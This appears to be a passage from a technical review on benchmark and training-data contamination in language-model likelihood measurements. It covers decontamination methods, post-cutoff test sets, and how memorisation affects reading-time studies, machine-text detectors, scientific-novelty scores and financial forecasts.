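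Developers still use this kind of search. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports that the developers searched all the training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. They then removed documents that matched any of the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched.

A low percentage of contaminated documents can be misleading, because 0.02% of a billion documents is still 200,000. Spiesberger and colleagues found that most test problems had at least one equivalent text in a training corpus, even though such texts were rare in the corpus.

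N-gram search looks for exact wording. Near-duplicate hashing finds documents that are mostly the same, such as two edited versions of one article. The most common method, MinHash, treats each document as a set of short word sequences and measures the similarity of sets $A$ and $B$ as the share of all their sequences that they have in common:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long, so MinHash uses a hash function to give each sequence a number that looks random and stores only the smallest one for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly $J$. With ten hash functions, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 agree on about eight of the ten numbers. Brown and colleagues used ten hash functions to remove near-duplicates within each of their datasets, which reduced the data by about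 10% on average.

MinHash is a poor way to find a short test passage inside a long page. If a 10,000-word page quotes a 100-word passage, the similarity is only about 0.01.

### Paloma

Most decontamination is meant to keep test questions out of training data. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark designed specifically for measuring perplexity. It contains about 124 million tokens from 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums, Wikipedia topics and programming languages. To get comparable scores, researchers first remove any training documents that overlap with the benchmark.

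Paloma's search compares paragraphs, so it can find a copied passage inside an otherwise new document. It records the test paragraphs in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. Several hash functions convert each paragraph into positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to one. To check a training paragraph, the program computes its positions and looks at those bits. If any bit is zero, the paragraph is certainly not in the test set. If all are one, it almost certainly is, though other paragraphs may have set the same bits by coincidence. The search ignores paragraphs with fewer than 13 tokens and removes the whole training document if any other paragraph matches.

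Magnusson and colleagues applied this filter to six public corpora. It removed between 0.002% of documents (the English part of mC4) and 2.753% (the Pile). They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each corpus, using the same tokenizer for all six and fixing the order of the training data to limit differences caused by recency.

The filter skips code, because programs consist largely of short lines that recur everywhere. It tends to remove long, often-quoted documents, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Magnusson and colleagues accept this in research models but advise caution with models meant for the public.

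Even text that is new to a model can give a meaningless score. One model had a perplexity of 391,171 on the arXiv papers in one corpus and 14 on a similar collection of academic papers in another. Magnusson and colleagues warn that file processing, rather than the papers' content, can cause such gaps.

Paloma protects against contamination only if the model's developer filtered the training data. Researchers still use its test texts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), for example, reports bits per byte on seven of Paloma's sources.

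### Missed copies and common phrases

A smaller $n$ catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Suppose a web page copies a 25-word question but changes the 13th word. The longest shared sequences are then the 12 words before the change and the 12 after it, so a 13-gram search misses the copy. An 8-gram search finds it, but also finds many stock phrases that are not evidence of contamination.

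Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four matching rules on 13 benchmarks, using seven Llama 1 and Pythia models and their training data. Each rule gives a test example a score from 0 to 1, and examples above a threshold count as contaminated. Older rules add up all the matches in an example, but Singh and colleagues proposed counting only the longest match.

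Suppose a 40-token question contains three eight-token stock phrases, each from a different web page. The older rule adds up the matches and gives a score of 0.6, while the longest-match rule gives 0.2. If someone has instead copied 20 consecutive tokens of the question, both rules give 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the older rule flags both questions and the longest-match rule flags only the copied one.

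They judged each rule by the estimated performance gain, the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the examples the rule marks as clean. The gain was significant in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark under the longest-match rule, and in 33 to 37 under the other rules. Searches with $n$ above 8 missed contamination that affected scores, as did searches that ignored strings that occurred only a few times in the training data. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 18% on the programming test HumanEval and 25% on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

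Those gains cannot be attributed to memorisation alone. Singh and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the clearest difference between performance on the whole benchmark and on its clean part, and a rule that happened to flag the easiest questions would also produce a large difference.

Many filters exempt phrases that occur often in the training data. Brown and colleagues ignored 13-grams that matched more than ten training documents, since most were stock phrases such as famous quotations and legal boilerplate. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large translated training corpus, uses a similar rule in its comparison experiments, removing documents only if the matching n-grams occur fewer than ten times in the corpus. Such rules are reasonable for stock phrases, but they can also exempt a test passage that dozens of websites have copied, and a model is especially likely to memorise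 such a passage.

Reworded text can escape detection whatever the choice of $n$. *K2-Horizon* warns that its search will not find paraphrased or translated questions. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published decontamination procedures and found that they removed few of the reworded duplicates known to be in the data.

### Comparing clean and contaminated subsets

If the model has already been trained, researchers can remove the contaminated examples from the test instead. Brown and colleagues did this after discovering their bug. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 answered 82.3% of all questions correctly, 89.9% of those flagged as contaminated and 79.3% of the clean ones. Memorisation may not explain the lower score on the clean questions, because a model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, had a similar drop. Brown and colleagues suspected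 that the questions people had copied from the web were easier.

The clean subset can also be too small or too unusual to represent the benchmark. On QuAC, a test of answering questions in conversation, only 38 of 7,353 questions were clean, and GPT-3 scored higher on those than on the full set (54.1 against 44.3). On DROP, a reading comprehension test, its score fell from 36.5 on the full set to 29.5 on the 7% of questions that were clean. However, every matching training document that Brown and colleagues checked contained the passage but not the questions or answers.

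An overlap of that kind is fairly harmless in a test of question answering, but it fully contaminates a measurement of the passage's likelihood. Anyone using a published contamination rate therefore needs to check whether it applies to the text they want to score.

A significance test does not remove the problem of difficulty. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, compared subsets with different amounts of overlap to random subsets of the same size:

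$$Z=\frac{\bar X-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar X$ is the model's score on the subset, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores on random subsets. On DROP, their model with 1 billion parameters scored 81.1 on questions with little overlap ($Z=-2.53$) and 85.5 on those with heavy overlap ($Z=4.85$). The result was significant with 13-grams but not with 20-grams. A value of $Z$ far from zero makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the subsets may still differ in difficulty. Scoring them with a model that did not train on the passages would help to reveal such a difference.

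Outsiders usually have no access to a model's training data. As a substitute, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training data for many models. They searched the web for each test question with its correct answer, then checked whether the archive had stored the pages they found. The check needed only the archive's list of addresses, which takes up 2.5 terabytes, whereas the archive itself grows by about 20 terabytes a month. To allow for small changes in wording, they used a similarity score instead of exact matching.

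A search of Common Crawl found matches for 45.8% of the questions in C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, 29.1% in MMLU, and 1.1% in WinoGrande, which was written from scratch. Models were up to 14% more accurate on the contaminated part of C-Eval, but showed little difference on MMLU. A page in Common Crawl may be missing from a model's training data, because developers filter the archive heavily. The search would also miss copies in books or private datasets.

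### Marker strings

The creator of a test set can make the search easier by adding a marker, often called a canary string, to every file. The marker is a long random identifier, usually with a request to exclude any document containing it from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, uses one. A developer then needs to search for only that string, and exact matching is enough to find it.

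This works only if the developer cooperates and the marker stays with the text. If someone pastes a question into a forum or translates the file, the copy usually loses the marker. Markers also cannot protect text that was on the web before anyone thought of testing models with it, such as a novel or a newspaper archive.

### Uncheatable Eval

A text written after training ended cannot have been in the training data. Uncheatable Eval, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, therefore regularly collects newly published fiction, news, encyclopaedia articles, scientific papers and code. Its July 2026 edition has 7,000 samples, 500 in each of 14 categories.

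Tan and colleagues discard very short samples and those with abnormal character sequences, and use MinHash to remove near-duplicates. They balance the languages in the non-English encyclopaedia articles. They then shorten each sample until it has at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so that every model is scored on the same text. The overall score is the plain average of the 14 compression rates, which prevents the categories with the most text from dominating.

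The table gives the compression rates, in per cent, for some of the 80 models. Lower is better.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Fiction | News | Mathematics papers | Python code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.3 | 9.17 | 7.46 | 5.98 | 4.15 | 6.00 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.7 | 9.73 | 8.25 | 5.78 | 4.24 | 6.24 |
| RWKV7-13.3B | 13.3 | 9.30 | 8.01 | 6.13 | 4.42 | 6.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 9.89 | 8.01 | 6.36 | 5.08 | 6.79 |
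| Llama-2-13B | 13.0 | 9.85 | 7.99 | 7.07 | 5.62 | 7.23 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 | 12.52 | 10.81 | 7.81 | 6.27 | 8.62 |

Size explains most of the differences. With $P$ for the number of parameters in billions, the curve that best fits all 80 models is

$$\mathrm{CR}=3.200\,P^{-0.290}+5.328$$

This gives 8.5% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 7.1% for 8 billion and 6.5% for 32 billion. The curve accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models.

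The ranking of models depends on the type of text. Qwen3.5-35B was better than Gemma-4-31B on mathematics papers but clearly worse on news. Models that did better on scientific papers than expected from their overall score also tended to do well on code, but doing well on code was unrelated to doing well on news.

The amount of preceding text also affects how models compare. Tan and colleagues scored 54 models on longer excerpts from scientific papers. Near the beginning of the excerpts, RWKV7-7.2B, which compresses its prefix into a fixed-size state, was 0.07 percentage points better than Qwen3-8B, which can attend to every earlier token. Between 16 and 32 kilobytes in, it was 0.37 points worse. A benchmark of short samples would rank the two models in the opposite order from one of long samples.

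### Scoring text from before and after the cutoff

Uncheatable Eval compares models on one recent period. Two earlier projects measured how well models predict text from different periods, which makes it possible to check whether the training cutoff matters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected text from each of the 83 months from January 2017 to November 2023 and scored 14 models on it.

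Their clearest evidence comes from two generations of Llama models. Most of the first generation's training data was from 2017 to 2020, while the second generation's cutoff was September 2022. Both generations compressed BBC news from before 2020 about equally well. On later articles, the first generation did markedly worse, while the second remained steady until its own cutoff.

The next table compares average compression rates for 2017–2022 with those for 2023. The program gzip, which has no training data, serves as a control.

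| | Wikipedia | BBC news | arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7.42% → 7.75% | 8.13% → 8.53% | 9.28% → 9.19% |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.57% → 4.67% | 7.24% → 7.99% | 8.39% → 8.38% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.37% → 4.00% | 6.66% → 7.37% | 8.30% → 8.24% |
| gzip | 37.78% → 37.66% | 36.49% → 37.29% | 33.07% → 33.00% |

LLaMA-65B's rate on Wikipedia rose by 31% by these figures, although the paper's text gives 20%. Gzip's rate did not rise, so the articles had not become less repetitive. On news, gzip's rate rose by 2%, so a small part of the models' increase may come from changes in the articles themselves.

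These scores also depend on how much preceding text the model can use. Li, Guo and colleagues normally split documents into separate chunks of about 2,000 tokens. When they let the chunks overlap, which gave tokens near the start of a chunk more context, Llama-2-7B's rate on 2023 Wikipedia fell from 7.54% to 7.28%. This drop is slightly larger than the gap between the model's 2017–2022 and 2023 scores, so scores from different periods are comparable only if the documents are split the same way.

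*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreshBench, which measures each model's code length on text from before and after the model's release. It also tests how well models predict future events, partly because closed models do not provide the probabilities needed to compute code length. Models were usually worse at predicting BBC news published after their release than earlier BBC news, but they were about equally good at predicting Wikipedia text from both periods.

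### New pages with old text

The Wikipedia result is flat because new Wikipedia articles are mostly about old subjects. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify a sample of about 500 texts, and it labeled 97.8% of the Wikipedia texts as being about historical matters and 91.9% of the BBC articles as being about recent ones. A new article on the history of India may take its facts, and perhaps some of its sentences, from much older sources.

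The problem is worse in the Wikipedia data that Li, Guo and colleagues used, because they followed the same 500 articles from month to month. The articles' average length grew only from about 55,000 characters in 2017 to 61,000 in 2023, so the 2023 versions probably kept much of their earlier text. LLaMA-65B compressed the 2017–2022 versions to less than half the size that LLaMA-7B did, but its advantage on news was only 11%. The larger model had probably memorised many of the articles. Its score on the 2023 versions was worse than on the earlier ones but still suspiciously good, so the 2023 versions are not a clean test.

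This may also explain why Zhu and colleagues found that larger models deteriorated more quickly on Wikipedia (a correlation of 0.504). The relationship was weaker on news. If a larger model has memorised more of the old articles, its performance will drop more when people rewrite them.

Removing duplicates within a new test set does not help if the training data contains the original. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that models may have trained on copies of their samples. News and new code are safer than encyclopaedia articles, although a news story may quote an old speech and a programmer may copy an old file.

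### Uncertain cutoffs and changing text

Many developers do not publish a precise training cutoff. Li, Guo and colleagues used 2023 as the test period for every model, although several came out in the second half of that year and may have trained on text from its first months. Zhu and colleagues avoided this risk by using the release date as the cutoff, since a released model cannot have trained on anything written later. But this counts the months between the real cutoff and the release as part of the past, although the model trained on no text from those months, which makes the difference between past and later text less clear.

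Likelihood can also change over time for reasons other than contamination. In FreshBench, arXiv papers suddenly became easier to predict around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scientists had begun to write more like language models, since ChatGPT use was at a peak. They did not test this directly, but the change cannot come from the models, because their parameters were fixed. If they are right, a good score on recent papers partly reflects how much those papers resemble machine writing.

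Topics and vocabulary also change over time, which favours models with later cutoffs. Suppose two models are equally good, but one has a cutoff a year earlier, and each year between the cutoff and the test adds 0.1 percentage points to the compression rate. The older model then scores 0.1 points worse, which is enough to reverse the order of models with close scores in Tan and colleagues' ranking.

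Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. The model with the later cutoff is the better choice for predicting this month's news, but a comparison of architectures or training methods has to account for the difference in cutoff dates.

Other differences between models can outweigh drift. Llama-2-13B, which has a cutoff of September 2022, predicted news from July 2026 slightly better than Qwen3.5-35B, a much larger model from 2026. Qwen did better on mathematics and code, which suggests that the mix of training data mattered more here than how recent the data was.

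The benchmark also needs fresh text over time, because later models may train on the samples once Tan and colleagues publish them. One month's text may be harder than another's, so scores from different editions are not directly comparable, and every model has to be scored again on each new edition. Researchers have also used post-cutoff text to study narrower questions, such as the novelty of scientific papers.

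### Training a model without the text

Researchers who train their own model can choose its training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used this approach to test whether contamination explained the benchmark gains from a method of selecting training data. The researchers removed every entry that shared a 13-gram with the benchmarks, or 0.13% of 630 million entries. They then repeated the selection on the remaining data and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters from scratch on 70 billion tokens. The paper concludes that contamination does not explain the gains. This is convincing for exact copies, but reworded questions could have passed the filter.

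Even after copies are removed, the remaining data may closely resemble the test. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) selects web pages partly by their similarity to the training questions of nine benchmarks. The test questions need not appear in these pages, so this is not contamination in the sense used here. But such pages train a model on the style and subjects of the test, so its likelihood on that kind of text is a weaker guide to its likelihood on text in general.

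Small training runs have become fairly cheap. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their model in 46 hours on 16 graphics processors for about $1,472. But they trained it only to predict responses to instructions, so it is not ready-made for measuring the likelihood of ordinary prose. By the usual estimate of training compute, one run in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* took about half as much computation as theirs. However, an experiment needs several runs, and a new test text may require repeating them all.

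The larger drawback is lower quality. The best 3-billion-parameter model in *FLUX* trained on 60 billion tokens and scored 32.1% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Llama 3.2 3B, which trained on 9 trillion tokens, scored 58.0% in the comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues. The two tests may have used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A weak model that has not seen the text is enough for some purposes. Psycholinguists, for instance, have trained models without the texts their participants read. Such a model is less useful for judging a large commercial model, because its results do not show how well the large model would predict the text without contamination.

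The training data of a date-limited model excludes all text from after a chosen day, rather than particular texts. *Mind the Gap* (2021), an early example of this approach, compares such models with a control model whose training data included other documents from the test period. It scores both models on the same later texts, so unusually difficult news in one month affects both, and the growing gap in perplexity between them measures drift. Increasing the date-limited model from 287 million to 448 million parameters lowered its perplexity by 5.5% but did not significantly change how fast the gap grew. This small range of sizes does not show whether models a hundred times larger would behave the same way.

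Date limits depend on reliable dates. A web page may show the date it was first published even if someone has edited it since. The date an archive saved the page is safer, because the saved copy cannot contain later text.

### What each method needs

Every likelihood measurement needs the model's log-probabilities to compute the final score. The methods differ in what else they require and in the errors they leave uncorrected.

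| Method | Training data | Log-probabilities | Compute | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing overlaps before training | Full access | For scoring only | A search and a full training run | Reworded, translated and very common copies |
| Scoring only the clean subset | Full access, or a public archive as a substitute | For scoring only | A search | Missed copies; a subset that is easier or harder than the whole |
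| Marker strings | None for the test's creator; full access for the developer | For scoring only | Very little | Copies without the marker; developers who ignore it |
| Text published after the cutoff | Only the cutoff date | From every model compared | One scoring pass per model for each new test set | Old text in new pages; wrong cutoffs; drift |
| Training without the text | A corpus the researcher controls | Always available | One training run per model | Reworded copies; a smaller and weaker model |
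| Training up to a chosen date | A corpus with reliable dates | Always available | One training run per date | Misdated text; drift; a smaller and weaker model |

For a released model with secret training data, text published after the training cutoff is usually the best choice. Its main weakness is that it can repeat older text. To reduce this problem, a researcher can search for each passage in web archives from before the cutoff and discard any that appear there. This would catch old speeches and copied code, but not reworded text or anything the archives missed.

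## What exposure did to published measurements

Researchers in several fields drew conclusions from model probabilities before anyone had checked whether the models had trained on the texts being measured. Some of the controls described above have since been applied in reading research, machine-text detection, studies of scientific novelty and financial forecasting. Contamination is the main concern in all four, while exposure bias matters mainly in machine-text detection.

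### Reading times and larger models

Psycholinguists measure reading times by recording how long people look at each word of a text, or how long they wait before pressing a key to see the next one. According to surprisal theory, readers slow down at words they find hard to predict. A model whose predictions match readers' expectations should therefore assign high surprisal to the words that people read slowly. In English data, surprisal from larger models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families predicted reading times worse than surprisal from smaller ones, even though larger models predict text better.

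Contamination was an obvious possible cause, because most of the passages in these experiments are available online. A model that has memorised a passage gives its words low surprisal, but the participants have not memorised it and still slow down at the difficult words. Larger models memorise more, so contamination alone could make them look like worse models of human readers.

*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) tested this explanation in two studies. The first searched training data for five collections of passages: newspaper editorials, extracts from the Brown Corpus, chapters of an Agatha Christie novel, short passages from the Provo Corpus, and ten texts that other researchers had edited to include difficult sentences. The training data were the 300 billion tokens of the Pile used to train the Pythia models and the 8.7 billion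 tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's undisclosed training set. For each passage, the researchers found the longest sequence of tokens that also appeared in the training data and counted how many times it appeared there.

Only the Provo Corpus had passages that appeared in full in both training sets, and most of its heavily overlapping passages occurred fewer than ten times. In the other collections, the longest matches were short compared with the passages. In the Pile, matches of more than 100 tokens occurred at most twice. Oh and colleagues conclude that the collections suffer little from contamination.

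That conclusion is somewhat too optimistic, because the *Hubble* experiments found a measurable drop in loss on passages with only four copies. Counting only the longest exact match can also miss a complete copy, because different punctuation would break a chapter of the novel into many short matches.

The second study is stronger because it does not depend on judging how much overlap is too much. Oh and colleagues divided Pythia's training data into 143 chunks and found 18 that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any of the passages. They trained models of 28 million, 70 million and 162 million parameters from scratch on ten of these chunks, which total about 20.9 billion tokens.

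To measure how well each model's surprisal predicted reading times, they fitted two regressions to about half of the reading data. Both used standard predictors, and one also used surprisal. They then compared the regressions on another quarter of the data:

$$\Delta\mathrm{LogLik}=\log P(\text{times}\mid\text{baseline and surprisal})-\log P(\text{times}\mid\text{baseline})$$

These values are log-likelihoods of reading times under a regression, not of text under a language model. A higher value means that surprisal added more information about reading times.

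Surprisal from the larger models still added less information on all five collections, although the models had trained on almost no text that overlapped with the passages.

Oh and colleagues then deliberately contaminated the same models by fine-tuning them on the passages for five or ten steps, with roughly one copy of all five collections in each step. Perplexity on the passages and the fit to reading times both fell most in the larger models. Contamination can therefore strengthen the trend, as suspected, but the trend also occurs without it. Oh and colleagues expect each fine-tuning step to have at least as much effect as one copy in pretraining, because the copies came last and in quick succession.

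The experiment does not establish how much of the original results came from contamination. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, about 74 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. It could memorise passages that the small models would not, so contamination might still explain some of the decline among the biggest models.

Earlier work by Oh and others instead attributes the trend mainly to names and other rare words, which large models predict more accurately than people seem to. A model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens can predict an obscure name that an ordinary reader would not expect.

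*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend when testing whether surprisal separates novel metaphors, such as "the arrested water", from conventional ones. On a corpus of existing English texts with human ratings of novelty, the AUC fell from 0.82 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.78 for the largest, but on sentences that linguists had written for an experiment, it rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

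Momen and colleagues suggest that word frequency explains the difference. In the corpus, novelty ratings are related to word rarity, whereas the linguists used the same words in novel and conventional metaphors. Contamination could produce a similar pattern, because published texts are more likely to be in the training data than sentences written for an experiment. The models scored each sentence without the text around it, which makes recall harder but does not rule it out. Without a test on models whose training data excluded both sets, frequency is the better-supported explanation, mainly because of the reading-time results.

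### Famous texts and detectors of machine writing

Some early detectors of machine writing relied on perplexity alone, since models tend to produce words to which other models also assign high probability. This approach fails when the text answers an unusual request. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request, but a detector scores it without the request, so the combination of words looks improbable and the text looks human.

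Their detector, Binoculars, therefore compares the surprisal of the text with the surprisal one would expect at the same positions. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B ($p$) and a version of it trained to follow instructions ($q$):

$$B(x)=\frac{-\sum_t\ln q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{-\sum_t\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\ln q(w\mid x_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the surprisal of the actual tokens under $q$. The denominator is the average surprisal under $q$ if $p$ had chosen the token at each position. Human texts score about 1 on average, and the detector classifies anything below 0.901 as machine-written. A GPT-4 passage about the capybara scored 0.73, although its perplexity was above the average for both human and machine texts. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, Binoculars detected more than 90% of the texts from ChatGPT and several other models.

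Dividing by the expected surprisal does not cancel the effect of memorisation. Suppose both models initially give ten tokens a probability of 0.1 each at some position. The actual and expected surprisal are both 2.30 nats, so their ratio is 1. After memorising the text, both models give the real token a probability of 0.9 and ten alternatives 0.01 each. The expected surprisal falls to 0.56 nats, but the actual surprisal falls further, to 0.11, so the ratio drops to 0.19.

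Exposure during training is probably why the US Constitution scored 0.76, well within the machine range. Few documents have more copies on the web. Edward Tian, who created the detector GPTZero, gave the same explanation when it flagged the Constitution, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The Constitution had the lowest score of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried, three of which fell on the machine side of the threshold. But the sample is small and hand-picked, and nobody knows what the Constitution would have scored under a version of Falcon that had not trained on it.

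Old-fashioned prose alone does not seem to cause such errors. The Dallas Express tried another detector, ZeroGPT, on two Texan documents from 1836. ZeroGPT rated the Texas Declaration of Independence 86.54% AI-written and Sam Houston's inaugural address 0%. The declaration is presumably more widely copied, but one pair of texts cannot establish the cause.

Hans and colleagues argue that the Constitution's score is correct for what they call a machine-text detector, because the score indicates whether a similar model could have produced the text, and a model can produce text it has memorised. They accept that the result may suit someone checking for plagiarism but not someone who wants to remove machine writing from a training corpus.

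The defence works only if a detector is meant to identify text that a model could write. Teachers usually want to know who wrote an essay, and for that purpose flagging the Constitution is a false positive. Even the claim that a model could write the Constitution goes beyond the measurement, because Binoculars scores each token after the real prefix. As the memorised mathematics solutions showed, a model can predict every token of a long text well and still rarely reproduce the whole text when sampling.

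Memorised and machine-written texts get similar scores from these detectors because the detectors work much like membership tests. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) notes that both threshold the same likelihood signals. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that many methods from both fields can be written as a comparison of a text's likelihood under a model with its likelihood under the true distribution of text. One method designed to detect machine writing outperformed the best existing membership tests at identifying training data. An unusually high likelihood alone cannot show whether a model wrote a text or trained on it.

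### Ordinary texts and current detectors

Most writing is much less famous than the Constitution, so false positives on ordinary text matter more in practice. They are hard to test for because the surest way to know that a person wrote a text is to choose one from before ChatGPT, and older public texts are more likely to be in the training data.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic texts from 2018 to 2022, with an emphasis on non-native writers. Some detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the texts and others flagged nearly all of them. The zero-shot detectors that used likelihoods flagged almost none. The models may have trained on many of these texts, so a few copies in the training data probably do not often push a text over the threshold. Detectors that used simpler token statistics flagged the most texts, which the paper attributes to the predictable style of non-native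 academic writing, not to memorisation.

Private documents can avoid the dilemma. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on university admissions essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Few of these essays are likely to have been in any training set. Both detectors rarely labelled the essays as AI-written, though Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when its "mixed" label also counted as a positive.

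Calibration also helps. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) set the thresholds of zero-shot detectors to allow 1% false positives on one set of human-written Kazakh texts. The detectors then flagged 0.6% to 1.4% of a second human-written set, although they missed much of the machine writing. If both sets are about equally likely to be in the training data, such a threshold already accounts for the average effect of contamination, but a text with thousands more copies in that data than the rest can still be falsely flagged.

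The best detectors of late 2026 make very few mistakes on ordinary text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on 9,687 English texts written by people. Pangram flagged none as AI-written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. The collection included peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and web pages, so these rates are weak evidence of how detectors handle the rare document that a model has memorized.

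Contamination also works differently in this test, because Desai's team asked the general-purpose models who had written each text instead of computing its likelihood. A model that recognised a human text from its training data could answer correctly without judging the style, which would make the measured false positive rate too low.

Desai and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model. Gemini flagged about four (0.5%) of the 812 articles that Pangram considered human. Contamination may have lowered the earlier rate, but some of the new articles may really be machine-written. The labels for this check also came from Pangram, whose maker employs one of the paper's authors. On 200 stories from after the training cutoffs, whose labels did not depend on Pangram, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, so contamination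 explains little of the detectors' success.

Desai and colleagues tested another shortcut by changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026. Each of three leading models then changed at most four of its 190 verdicts on who had written the prose, no more than it did when given the same prompt twice. The models sometimes cited an early date as evidence of human writing, but their verdicts seldom depended on it.

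### Perplexity as a measure of scientific surprise

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) uses perplexity to estimate how surprising a scientific paper is. A model trained on the existing literature should predict a conventional abstract well and an unconventional one badly. Zhang and Evans scored the abstracts of more than two million papers with five models: two sizes of OLMo, Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and GPT-2.

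A breakthrough that was in a model's training data could look routine, so each model scored only papers published after its training cutoff. The cutoff for OLMo and Llama-3-8B was March 2023, which left 1.86 million papers. GPT-2, which had a much earlier cutoff, scored 297,101 papers from 2018 to 2020.

As a check on the measure, 11 scientists nominated 33 papers they considered surprising and 20 they considered unsurprising. With Llama-3-8B, the surprising papers had an average perplexity of 13.20 and the unsurprising ones 9.63. In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers were more common in the journals with the highest and lowest impact factors. Reviewers used more words such as "perhaps" and "might" when discussing high-perplexity papers. In the humanities, these papers were less common in the top journals.

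The correlation between log-perplexity and a conference paper's average rating was as low as 0.03 for some models, and with a journal's impact factor it was as low as 0.04. Correlations this small account for less than 0.2% of the variation. With more than a million papers, even an association this small is statistically significant.

The design also relies on the journal publication date, but the text often became public earlier. Many scientists post a preprint months or years before the journal version, usually with nearly the same abstract. A paper published in a journal in April 2023 could have been online throughout 2022 and so entered Llama-3-8B's training data. The risk is highest for papers published soon after the cutoff and in fields such as physics and computer science, where preprints are routine.

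Contamination could weaken some measured relationships and create others. If papers with preprints reach prestigious journals more often, contamination lowers the perplexity of papers in those journals, and the true link between surprise and prestige is stronger than the measured one. Zhang and Evans found that, within the top journals, papers with higher perplexity received fewer citations in the short term (correlations of −0.12 or stronger). Contamination could create this link, because papers with preprints have had longer to collect citations and contamination would also lower their perplexity. Restricting the analysis to papers with no public version before the cutoff would show how much of the relationship remains.

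A rough comparison of sizes suggests that contamination could more easily shift a correlation of 0.03 than explain the gap in perplexity between the two groups of nominated papers. That gap corresponds to about 0.32 nats per token, while one added copy of each book in the LibriSpeech experiment lowered the loss by only about 0.02 nats per word. Abstracts often have several copies, on preprint servers and in databases, but contamination would still have to affect the unsurprising papers much more than the surprising ones to explain the gap.

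Factors other than contamination could also distort these measurements. Retracted papers had an average perplexity of 11.99 under Llama-3-8B, compared with 9.19 for all papers, and this difference may reflect poor prose as much as surprising ideas. Zhang and Evans tested the effect of wording by replacing up to ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with dictionary synonyms, which changed perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. They regard this as small, but in a normal distribution a shift of half a standard deviation would move a typical paper past almost a fifth of the others. The pattern in journal prestige persisted after they controlled for abstract length, publication month and field, so differences in preprint habits between fields are unlikely to explain all of it.

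### Forecasts that recall the outcome

Economists have asked language models to read a headline and judge whether it is good or bad news for a company's shares. They usually test the method on past headlines, for which the later share prices are known. But a model may have trained on reports of what happened next, a problem economists call lookahead bias.

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) illustrates this bias with a headline of 28 July 2020 about a government loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients. The next day's news reported that the shares had soared. A model trained on both could call the loan good news because its training data included the rise, rather than by predicting the loan's effect.

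The likelihood of the headline is a poor measure of this problem, because a model can learn the outcome without training on that headline. The first version of the paper nevertheless used it, calculating the Min-K% score of the prompt and citing that score's AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, the benchmark whose members and non-members differ in date.

The revised version asks about the outcome directly. It gives Llama-3.3-70B, whose training cutoff is December 2023, the name of a company and a date, and asks whether the share price rose or fell that day. The prompt contains no news, and the permitted answers are "up", "down" and "unknown". The Lookahead Propensity is

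$$\mathrm{LAP}=P(\text{up})+P(\text{down})$$

LAP uses only the probabilities of the answer tokens, so it measures recall of an outcome, not the likelihood of a passage. It does not measure whether the recall is correct, because a model that assigns probability 1 to a wrong answer also has a LAP of 1.

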